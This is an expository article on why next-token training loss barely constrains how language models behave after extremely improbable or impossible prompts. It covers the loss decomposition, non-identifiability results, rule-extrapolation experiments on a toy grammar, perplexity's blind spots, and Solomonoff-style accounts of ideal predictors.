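# How language models behave on sequences too improbable to affect their training loss, and what architecture and optimiser have to do with it

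## What next-token training scores, and which sequences it hardly touches

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. It generates writing by repeatedly picking a next piece, adding it to the text and running the network again. The chat systems in common use start out as models of this kind. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, largely from the web, and score them only on how much probability they gave to what actually came next. The more often a text appears, the more it affects this score, so text that almost never appears has almost no effect. The network still returns a full set of probabilities after any input, even gibberish, and researchers have tried to work out whether the form of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, or the training text determines those probabilities.

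This matters in practice because people constantly use models on inputs that the training text never contained. For example, a prompt with twenty solved examples of a private task, followed by an unsolved one, is unlike most web text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a good training score does not guarantee that a model can learn a task from such examples, and that this ability needs its own explanation.

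### Tokens and the probability of a sequence

The pieces are tokens, commonly chosen by byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this step tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabularies hold between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Most English words become one token, usually with the preceding space attached, while rare words are split into several.

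A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to any whole sequence, through the chain rule:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using a simple model that looks back only one word and was trained on questions put to a restaurant guide. For "I want English food", the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5 for the words and 0.68 for the end of the sentence. Their product is about 0.000031. Because no factor exceeds 1, the product tends to shrink as the sequence grows, so people work with logarithms. The negative log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, measured in bits for base-2 logarithms and in nats for natural ones (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

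The tokens that someone gives a model are the prompt, and the tokens it produces after them are the completion.

### The training loss

At each position in a training document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at that position is 0.82 nats if the next word is "all" and 2.5 nats if it is "that". The probabilities of the other words affect the loss only because all four must sum to one. The training loss is the average of these losses over the training text, which needs no labelling because it already contains the correct next tokens.

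Write p for the true distribution of text and q for the model. The loss to expect on a fresh sequence is then

Σ p(x) × (−log q(x)),

with the sum running over all sequences x. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of p, the unpredictability that no model can remove. Whatever a model loses beyond that is the KL divergence between p and q. The important part of the formula is the p(x) in front. Suppose that some prompt turns up once in a trillion positions, and that the model's prediction after it is 10 nats worse than it could be. The average loss rises by 10⁻¹¹ nats, which no loss curve would show. Where p(x) is exactly zero the term vanishes. A very low-probability sequence, in the sense that matters here, is one whose share of the expected loss is negligible or zero, and researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD).

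### What adjusts the weights, and what it adjusts

Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A gradient lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns this list into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. Adam rescales each weight's step according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Muon, a newer optimiser, computes the update for a whole matrix of weights together.

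Architecture is the structure of the network, especially how earlier tokens influence the next prediction. In a Transformer, the standard design, each position has direct access to all earlier positions. An LSTM, an older design, keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size memory, and their update rule allows fast training on long texts.

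A prompt that never occurs in training produces no gradient. But the same weights serve every input, so each change that improves the prediction of ordinary text also alters what the network does on text absent from training. How it alters that behaviour depends partly on inductive bias, which is whatever leads training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. The architecture is an obvious source of this bias. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimiser is another, and that the field has been too ready to judge optimisers by speed alone. In one of its demonstrations, a small network was trained from the same initial weights with different optimisers to classify scrambled images of handwritten digits. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, produced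 an internal representation with fewer significant dimensions than SGD or a variant of Adam did. This result applies to language models only by analogy.

### Two kinds of improbable text

If a model's loss on an ordinary 100-token passage averages 3 bits per token, the model assigns the passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁹⁰. Every ordinary passage of that length has a probability of about that size.

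Three bits per token is a rough but reasonable figure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) models stories as random trees and gets about 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits, per token for one setting of the model. Estimates for 925 Reddit stories settle near the rate the theory predicts as the stories get longer. At the low end, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, assume at least 1.8 bits for most tokens, based on the best losses then achieved on the Pile, a large public corpus.

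Information theory calls passages like this one typical. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines the typical set as the sequences of a given length whose average negative log-probability per symbol is close to the entropy rate, the long-run average unpredictability of the source. As length grows, the set's total probability approaches 1. If the entropy rate is 3 bits per token, there are roughly 2³⁰⁰ typical passages of 100 tokens, each with a probability near 2⁻³⁰⁰, and together they account for almost everything anyone would write at that length.

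Drawing 100 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 2¹⁵⁶¹, each with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁶¹. A good recipe is as likely to be drawn as any other string of that length, but very few of the possible strings are text. With 2³⁰⁰ typical passages among 2¹⁵⁶¹ strings, the chance of drawing one is about 2⁻¹²⁶¹. Almost every string drawn is therefore unlike any training document. Its probability under the distribution of real text is a separate quantity, which nobody can compute but which is effectively zero.

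The theory fits language only loosely, because the theorem behind the typical set assumes a source whose statistics do not change over time, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that natural language is not such a source. A firmer result holds for a model's own output. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that, in a long text generated by a model, the average negative log-probability per token is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the model's predictions along the way. Even highly probable text can fall outside the typical set by being too predictable. Jurafsky and Martin note that always taking the most likely next token tends to give generic and repetitive prose, which can be atypical in this way. A low-probability sequence is also not necessarily ungrammatical. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that an ungrammatical sequence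 has a small probability under a language model, not a zero one, and the web contains many mistakes.

### The heavy tail of language

Any one rare sequence does not matter to the loss, but together rare sequences make up most of what people write. Merrill and colleagues measured this by searching the 334 billion tokens of the Pile for pieces of newer writing from Reddit and scientific papers. They used text from after the Pile's collection date because a quarter of the Pile's own held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with its training part. In the newer text, 5% of two-token runs were absent from the Pile, as were 98% of ten-token runs and all hundred-token runs. For each token in the newer text, the longest run ending there that also occurred in the Pile averaged 4.74 tokens.

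New words and sequences keep appearing as a corpus grows, at any practical scale. Jurafsky and Martin give the rule of thumb that the number of different words in a corpus grows a little faster than the square root of its length, so doubling the vocabulary takes somewhat less than four times the text. For longer units, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) uses an estimate due to the statistician I. J. Good. The probability that the next item is new is about N₁/N, where N is the number of items so far and N₁ is the number that have occurred exactly once. If four million of ten million items have occurred once, the next has a 40% chance of being new. For runs of three or more tokens from a web corpus, the estimate was still substantial after ten million samples. Linguists call this a heavy tail, meaning that a great many very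 rare events together make up much of the probability.

LeBrun and colleagues illustrate the difference between the tail and noise with two strings that have presumably never occurred in any corpus. One is about a pond in a Montreal park that was full of Diet Coke, and the other begins "Certain nak indicate liberationing among". Any reader can tell them apart, but counting can't, because both counts are zero. A model that gave zero probability to everything new would have an infinite loss on the next document, so to do well on new text, a model has to learn regularities that carry over from old sentences to new ones.

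Some of those regularities are very general. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined tokens that OLMo 2 models predict accurately even though the preceding context has an estimated count below ten in the training text. In every example it reports, the last few tokens of the context had appeared earlier in the same document, with the same continuation. Training on ordinary text rewards copying what followed last time, and this copying does not depend on knowing the particular words. A model can therefore learn what to do in contexts that never appeared in training, so an input's rarity does not by itself show that the model's behaviour on it is arbitrary.

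### Three inputs and two questions

Three examples cover most of the experiments on very low-probability sequences.

- **abaa**, from a toy language. The grammar allows some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb. Reizinger and colleagues describe it by two rules, that the counts match and that no a follows a b. The string abaa breaks the second rule, and no continuation can repair it, so its probability in the training data is exactly zero. A model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's.
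- A string of random tokens, like the even draw above. LeBrun and colleagues tested models on strings of this kind with an average length of about ten tokens. Real corpora contain spam and corrupted files, so here one can say only that the probability is negligible.
- A sensible sentence cut into unusual tokens. A tokeniser always cuts a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually permits others: " cat", normally one token, could be a space, "c" and "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, note that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. To a reader the sentence is ordinary. As a sequence of tokens it never occurred in training. Every cut decodes to the same characters, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this to isolate the effect of the cutting from everything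 else.

For each of these sequences x, we can measure the probability q(x) that the model assigns to it. We can also supply x as a prompt and measure the probability q(y | x) of each possible completion y. These are different quantities, though easy to confuse. The probabilities of the completions sum to one however improbable the prompt is. For example, two models might both assign abaa a probability below one in a billion, but one might continue it with bb while the other stops.

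The total probability that a model gives to sequences that never occur raises its loss, because that probability is taken from sequences that do occur. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measured this effect for tokens that would split the text in a way the tokeniser never does. Ruling out all such tokens lowered the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 0.792348 to 0.792140 nats per byte, a reduction of about 0.0002. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the reduction was about 0.0003. Training had already moved nearly all the probability off these impossible splits. It had much less control over what either model would write after a prompt split in such a way, because a prompt that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the loss, whatever follows it.

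## Why the training loss leaves this behaviour open

The chain rule, which builds the probability of a text out of next-token probabilities, also splits the loss into pieces. The KL divergence between the true distribution p and the model q is the average of ln p(x) − ln q(x) over texts x drawn from p. Both logarithms are sums with one term per token, and each term depends only on that token and its context c, meaning the tokens before it. Grouping the terms by context gives

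KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) × KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c)).

In this sum, p(c) is the probability that a text begins with c, and the factor after it measures how far the model's prediction of the next token is from the truth. The excess loss is therefore the sum of the model's errors after every context, each multiplied by how often that context occurs.

A context with probability 10⁻¹² on which the model is wrong by 20 nats adds only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the loss. For it to add even a thousandth of a nat, the model would have to be wrong by a billion nats.

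Training uses a finite sample, so very rare contexts may never appear in it. If a context comes up once in a trillion positions, a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains it about ten times, and those positions produce gradients. If it comes up once in a quadrillion positions, the corpus most likely doesn't contain it, in which case it contributes nothing to the training loss.

Contexts that are individually rare can still affect the loss together. A hundred billion contexts with a probability of 10⁻¹² each have a total probability of 0.1. If a model's loss were 20 nats too high after every one of them, its average loss would rise by 2 nats, which is a very large increase. The training loss therefore leaves behaviour open only where a whole group of similar contexts has negligible total probability.

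### What a low loss rules out

A low loss does limit how often a model produces impossible text of its own accord. Let A be a set of sequences with true probability zero, such as all the strings outside the toy grammar of a's followed by equally many b's, written aⁿbⁿ. *PCFG vs LLM*, an informal research note about training language models on such grammars, derives the limit in a few lines. Let q′ be the model with A removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up so that they sum to one. Outside A, q(x) equals (1 − q(A)) × q′(x), and p never produces anything inside A, so

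KL(p‖q) = −ln(1 − q(A)) + KL(p‖q′) ≥ −ln(1 − q(A)).

Rearranging gives q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL), so a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can put a total of at most about 1% of its probability on impossible strings. The note speculates that real training removes ungrammatical strings abruptly, and faster than this worst case requires.

The KL divergence in this bound is for a whole text, whereas developers usually report loss per token. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and the cap on q(A) rises to 99.995%, which is too high to be a useful limit. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes mixing an excellent image model with noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the original model did, so its log-likelihood is lower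 by at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, per image. Models of small photographs can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over a text of 1,000 tokens, 4.61 nats would be less than 0.005 nats per token.

Used as a next-token predictor, this mixture would write noise 99 times in 100 without a prompt, but would write well after a few ordinary words. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the good model gives the first token of a text a probability of one in eight. The mixture gives that token little more than a hundredth of that probability, so nearly all of its 4.6 nats of extra loss come from the first token. The token is also far more probable under the good model than under the noise, so from the second token on, the mixture's predictions are almost entirely those of the good model.

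Small figures per token add up in real models too. In the tests of OLMo 2 described earlier, ruling out impossible token splits lowered the larger model's loss by about 0.0002 nats per byte, or roughly one nat over 5,000 bytes. If the text the model generates resembles the test text, it has about a 60% chance of making at least one impossible split in a document of that length.

The training loss limits how often the model produces impossible sequences, but not how it continues them. Every impossible text has a first token at which it becomes impossible. The loss penalises any probability the model gives to that token, but doesn't depend on what the model would do afterwards. For example, the research note's version of aⁿbⁿ gives the string ab a probability of 0.2, and after ab the only possible continuation is the end of the string. If a model gives 5% to another a there, its excess loss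 is 0.2 × −ln 0.95, or about 0.01 nats, and training will push the 5% down. Once the prompt is aba, p(c) is zero, so the loss is the same whether the model adds a b to even up the counts, stops, or writes a's for ever.

The note proposes separating the two quantities by training a model on aⁿbⁿ with n = 5 left out. After five a's, the next token in the training data is always another a, so the model should learn to give b almost no probability there, and the whole string aaaaabbbbb will have a probability near zero. The note's hypothesis is that the model will still add the three missing b's when prompted with aaaaabb. The loss penalises only the first b and does not discourage a correct ending after it.

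*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of what the loss buys. It considers tests that try to tell a model's text from training text by looking at a window of k tokens. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "yes" to the one and to the other. For texts of n tokens, the advantage of any such test is at most

√( k/(2n) × KL(p‖q) ).

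With 1,000-token texts, a 20-token window and a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, that is about 0.03. The paper also argues that the loss need not be near its floor, because minimising it approximately is enough to ensure that no recurrent network up to a given size can tell the output from training text. This guarantee is stronger than the cap on impossible strings because it covers coherence over many tokens, but it concerns typical text and gives no weight to prompts that the training distribution never generates.

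### Different models with the same loss

When several models fit the data equally well, we can't tell from the data which one is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and Reizinger and colleagues distinguish three forms of it in language models.

The training loss does not constrain a model's predictions after aba, because that prompt has exactly zero probability in the training distribution. Two models can make the same predictions in every context with positive probability and completely different ones after an impossible prompt. Their losses are then identical on any amount of text from the training distribution, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. The same is true of practical networks, which give every token at least a little probability. This keeps their total loss slightly above the minimum, but an impossible context still has exactly zero weight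 in the loss.

The approximate form covers prompts that are possible but very improbable. Two models can differ on these prompts in a behaviour that people care about, even though the KL divergence between the models is too small to measure. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. They start from a true distribution under which in-context learning works, meaning that after a prompt with enough examples, the most probable continuation is the right answer. They then construct a second distribution, qₙ, that matches the true one everywhere except after prompts made of n examples, where it changes the probabilities of the two leading answers so that the wrong one is more probable. Strings of n concatenated examples become rarer as n grows, so a large enough n brings qₙ within any chosen KL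 divergence of the true distribution, however small, while qₙ still favours the wrong answer after prompts of n examples.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, and the rival model swaps these probabilities. The divergence at that context is 0.6 × ln 2 − 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21 nats. If prompts of this kind have a total probability of one in a billion, the rival's excess loss is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, yet a user who always takes its most probable answer to these prompts gets the wrong one every time.

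The proposition shows that a proof of in-context learning can't rest on low loss alone and needs a further premise about which models training tends to find. But the rival is built by hand, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient training would find it. The rival is also a different model for each n, so the one that fails with forty examples may do well with twenty or eighty. To behave this way, a network would need some internal means of recognising prompts of exactly that length, even though this wouldn't lower its loss. Ordinary text is also full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, so training does reward some of the skills that in-context learning draws on.

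In the remaining form, two networks compute exactly the same function, and so behave identically on every input, including the impossible ones, but have different weights. This difference can affect how they respond to further training. For example, suppose a single unit multiplies its input by u, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by v. The settings u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input. If both are trained a little further with SGD on the same new example, the change in output is, to first order, proportional to u² + v². This is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the second unit's output changes about fifty times as much. With an optimiser like Adam, whose first steps have nearly the same size for every weight, the change is proportional to u + v and the ratio is about five. Reizinger and colleagues connect this form to fine-tuning,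 the further training of a finished model on a new task, where models with equal loss can respond differently.

Models with nearly the same outputs can also have very different internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies a broad class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under certain conditions, two models in this class with exactly the same output distribution are known to have internal representations related by a linear transformation, so that one is essentially a stretched or rotated copy of the other. The paper shows that this need not hold when the distributions are only nearly equal, which is the most that real training achieves. It constructs two models with a small KL divergence between them whose representations are highly dissimilar and related by a non-linear transformation. Like the in-context learning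 rival, these models are constructions, so they show that the loss permits such differences but not how often training produces them.

### A Transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ

Reizinger and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives some evidence of what training does find. They trained a small Transformer on strings from aⁿbⁿ by next-token prediction, then gave it eight-token prompts in which the a's and b's were already in an impossible order. As with abaa, the model could still follow the counting rule by finishing with equal numbers of a's and b's, which researchers call rule extrapolation.

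Averaged over 20 random seeds, which set the initial weights and other chance elements of training, the model followed the counting rule on 43.7% of these prompts. The researchers then trained an adversarial version, with extra training to break the rule after impossible prompts, and an oracle version, with extra training to follow it.

| Training | Validation loss | Counting rule kept |
|---|---|---|
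| Next-token prediction only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |

The three models' losses differ by at most 0.0024. The models with lower loss also keep the rule better, but with only three models that could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the losses would have no reason to expect that one model always breaks the rule and another usually keeps it.

The adversarial and oracle versions show that this architecture can produce either behaviour at about the same loss, so the architecture alone does not determine what happens after an impossible prompt. Ordinary training gave a result in between, with the model keeping the counting rule 43.7% of the time. A model that always stopped at once would keep the rule 28% of the time on prompts drawn uniformly from the 247 strings of eight a's and b's in which some a comes after a b, because 69 of those strings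 already contain four of each letter. The difference suggests that the ordinarily trained model has a weak tendency to carry the rule over.

Results ranged from 33.9% to 62.9% across random seeds, with the same architecture and training procedure. The model's behaviour on impossible prompts therefore depends partly on chance, and someone comparing two architectures on a single run each could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of architecture. Later work with other architectures and formal languages found that rule extrapolation was common, though its strength varied with both the architecture and the language.

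The experiment used a language with two letters and two rules. This single case is enough to show that models with equal losses can behave in opposite ways, but it doesn't establish how much behaviour can vary at equal loss among models trained on the web, where a strange prompt usually shares words, grammar and layout with much ordinary text.

### Errors that averaging hides

An error can have a negligible effect on the average loss even when the sequence isn't rare. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to long sequences. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so log-perplexity is the same as that loss. In the paper's task, the model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and then has to copy the string.

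If a Transformer copies some endlessly long string correctly and with certainty at every length, then for every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly. The log-perplexity on these other strings tends to zero as they get longer. The proof assumes that the model always outputs the most probable token and that its position encoding meets a condition, which most current designs satisfy. The architecture causes these errors because changing a small part of the input affects the output less as the input gets longer, until the model treats the changed string like the original.

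One of their test strings is all zeros, and the other is zeros with a single 1 at the end. Suppose a model writes only zeros in both cases and gives the final 1 a probability of one in a million. It copies the second string incorrectly, with a loss of 13.8 nats at the final position, but its average loss over 1,000 positions is only 0.014 nats.

A small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits showed the predicted pattern. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the second one correctly collapsed, while the two log-perplexities moved closer together. Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, followed the same trend with much more noise, partly because it sometimes miscounted and predicted the end of its answer too early.

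This result differs from those above in two ways. First, the architecture forces the failure, since no choice of optimiser or training data would let such a Transformer copy every long string. After an impossible prompt in aⁿbⁿ, by contrast, the same network could learn either behaviour. Second, a model can train on the missing examples and learn almost nothing from them, because Veličković and colleagues show that the gradient from a miscopied string shrinks to nothing as the string gets longer. As they acknowledge, most of this effect comes from averaging over positions, and a score computed only on the tokens that matter would not necessarily have the same problem.

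Veličković and colleagues find a second problem, unrelated to length. A model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer probability 1 − γ has a log-perplexity of −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ. A model that is right 90% of the time and 90% confident scores 0.325. A model that is right 95% of the time and 99.9% confident scores 0.346, which is worse, because when it is wrong it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1%. When they followed many checkpoints of a model learning to tell whether the number of ones in its input was odd or even, they found that choosing among checkpoints by perplexity went wrong mainly when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the training inputs.

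### Models that have not reached the minimum

For a long time, theorists of deep learning mostly studied the interpolation regime, in which a network has so many weights that it can fit its training data perfectly in many different ways. They wanted to explain why training tends to find a fit that also works on new data. Reizinger and colleagues argue that language models require going further, to what they call the saturation regime, in which training loss and test loss are both near their minimum but models still differ. Good performance on new text from the same source can't explain these differences, because all the models share it. In Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2025), a commentary on their own work, they call the comparison of models by test loss "nearly meaningless" and ask for research on the inductive biases that come from architecture,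 data and optimisation.

One objection is that real models have not reached the minimum loss. Reizinger and colleagues concede that large language models only come near saturation. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the next-token stage of training, before developers turn the model into an assistant. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A loss still falling at that rate has not reached its minimum. Raschka (2026) draws the same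 conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too.

The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is less certain than its direction. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the held-out set is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokeniser with longer tokens splits a text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so without a correction the slow years could look slower than they were.

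The objection weakens only part of the argument. The loss multiplies the error after a context c by p(c) at every stage of training, however good the model is. One slow year of OpenAI's progress, 0.022 nats, is about a billion times the 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats at stake in the example of the rare context. A change that small would be undetectable within the year's improvement, and a model with a much lower loss is under no more direct pressure on that context than its predecessor was. Further progress can still change what the model does there as a side effect, because the same parameters process every input.

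Equal losses guarantee equal skill on ordinary text only at the minimum. There, two models must agree wherever the training distribution puts any real probability, so any remaining differences concern rare or impossible inputs or the arrangement of the weights. Above the minimum, two models with the same loss can make different errors; one may be better at code and the other at dialogue. A difference between them on a strange prompt might then reflect what each learned about common text, and have little to do with any bias of the architecture or optimiser towards one of several equally good solutions. Researchers can calculate the minimum for a toy grammar and see how near a model is to it. They can't do this for natural text, because its entropy is unknown.

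"Nearly meaningless" is also too strong for models whose losses differ by a lot. Raschka notes how well log-perplexity still tracks perceived performance in practice, and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 provides poor evidence about what next-token training leaves open. thezvi sees little difference in loss between them, although GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was far more capable, but most of that gain came from training after the next-token stage, as thezvi also says. Better evidence comes from holding the data and the loss fixed and changing only the architecture, the optimiser or the seed.

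## What an ideal predictor would do, and why that settles little

Since the training loss leaves behaviour on very improbable prompts open, some researchers have tried to predict it by reasoning about what a perfect predictor would do. For a prompt x and a completion y, a perfect predictor of text would return the conditional probability

p(y | x) = p(xy) / p(x).

This ratio has a definite value for any nonzero p(x), however small. Take a prompt of 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and suppose that one document in a million is a corrupted file full of random tokens. The probability that a document is such a file and starts with this prompt is about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹⁴, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that one document in a billion opens with a random string and then continues in ordinary prose, perhaps because it is about passwords. The probability that a document is of this kind and starts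 with the prompt is about 10⁻¹⁰³. If nothing else is likely to produce the prompt, a perfect predictor assigns a probability of about 99.9% to more gibberish and about 0.1% to prose.

The right answer therefore depends on how common two rare kinds of document are, and a wrong answer barely raises the training loss. After a prompt that is impossible in the toy language, such as abaa, the formula gives 0/0, so even a perfect predictor of the training text has no right answer.

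### Prompts as evidence about the world

Writers on AI alignment have built a broader theory on this formula. They view a language model as a kind of simulator that has learned the regularities of the world behind its training text, and the prompt as setting the starting conditions. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike. A powerful model would infer the most likely ways for the world to reach that point and write the broadcast accordingly, taking into account how society had changed in the meantime.

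*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful account of what an ideal predictor would do. It compares the process that collects and filters web text to a camera pointed at the world. The model predicts what the camera will record, and predicting well requires some representation of the world behind the recording. The model treats a prompt as evidence that the camera has recorded certain tokens. It infers which states of the world could have produced them, and from those predicts what would come next. If a prompt describes someone leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about that person might infer that they are going home to their family. If it had information that they grew up there, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

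This theory makes some predictions about prompts that never occurred in training, because a model of the world can cover situations that nobody has written about. But as Hubinger and colleagues stress, the prompt is evidence only that certain tokens exist, not that what they describe is true. Nearly every text so far that claims to be a last broadcast before an asteroid strike has been fiction, so a perfect predictor of web documents should probably continue the prompt as a story, which could be very different from what a real broadcaster would say.

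*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes a similar case, in which a model wrote reviews of non-existent films in the voices of truthful fictional characters. If the model were simulating those characters, one would expect them to admit that they had never heard of the film, but they reviewed it anyway. This makes sense for a document predictor, because people who haven't heard of a film seldom publish reviews of it. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* adds that many different authors could usually have written a given prompt, so the prediction averages over many processes that might have produced the text. Two people can therefore agree that a model is an ideal predictor and still expect different completions, because they disagree about what it is predicting.

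Networks also can't do everything a perfect predictor would. If a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, a perfect predictor would read each product and write down its factors. For large enough primes, no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A network has to do something else, which we can't infer from the definition of a perfect predictor.

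The main weakness of the theory is that next-token training doesn't guarantee a model of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues concede that knowing only that a model was trained on prediction doesn't rule out arbitrary behaviour off-distribution. They list other possible descriptions of a language model, including a loose collection of heuristics, and argue that a predictive model of the world is a plausible one. Their argument rests on a hypothesis about what training produces, which low loss alone can't confirm.

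### Weighting explanations by their simplicity

To choose among explanations that fit the data equally well, a predictor needs a preference that the data did not supply. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to know f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9. Experience with other functions doesn't remove the problem, because using that experience to learn which functions to expect also requires a preference that the data did not supply.

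Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, fills the gap with a preference for short programs. First one fixes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an explanation is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on that machine. Each explanation pᵢ, a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences, gets a starting weight of 2^(−Kᵢ), so an explanation that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The prediction is the weighted average

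p_S(x) = Σ 2^(−Kᵢ) × pᵢ(x),

and as data arrive, the weights shift towards the explanations that predicted them well. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) gives an equivalent picture, in which one feeds random bits to the machine as a program and asks how often it prints x.

No computer can run the ideal predictor exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A simple program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable method can eventually learn every computable pattern.

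Solomonoff induction is nevertheless attractive because of a strong convergence theorem. If the data come from a computable source μ, then with μ-probability 1 its predictions converge to those of μ. This guarantee excludes any set of sequences that μ has no chance of producing, such as the set of all strings that break the rules of aⁿbⁿ.

A second result holds for every individual sequence. The mixture gives each sequence at least 2^(−Kᵢ) times the probability that explanation i gives it, so its total loss exceeds that explanation's by at most Kᵢ bits. On an impossible string, however, the true source has infinite loss, so this bound does not constrain the mixture. Comparing the mixture with another explanation gives a finite limit, but a loose one. If that explanation takes 1,000 bits, the mixture could give the right token a probability of only 1/1,024 a hundred times and stay within the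 limit. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states more generally that these error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large on any particular sequence. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### A version for impossible prompts

Standard Solomonoff induction reads one long sequence, so the training text and the prompt have to be joined end to end. A language model instead learns from many separate documents, and its weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) adapts the theory to this situation with two changes.

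First, the weight of each explanation depends only on the training data D, not on the prompt. Second, an explanation is now a complete list of next-token predictions, with an entry for every prompt, including prompts to which the explanation assigns zero probability. The list needs these entries because the probabilities of whole texts do not determine what the explanation predicts after such prompts.

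The prediction for the next token y after prompt x is then

p_R(y | x, D) = Σ wᵢ(D) × pᵢ(y | x),

where wᵢ(D) is proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) × pᵢ(D). Suppose that two lists agree on every prompt that can occur in training and differ only on impossible ones. They give any possible training set the same probability, so p₁(D) = p₂(D), and

w₁(D) / w₂(D) = 2^(K₂ − K₁).

The ratio stays at its starting value however many training strings there are. Mészáros and colleagues point out that completions of impossible prompts therefore depend on the prior weights even with unlimited data.

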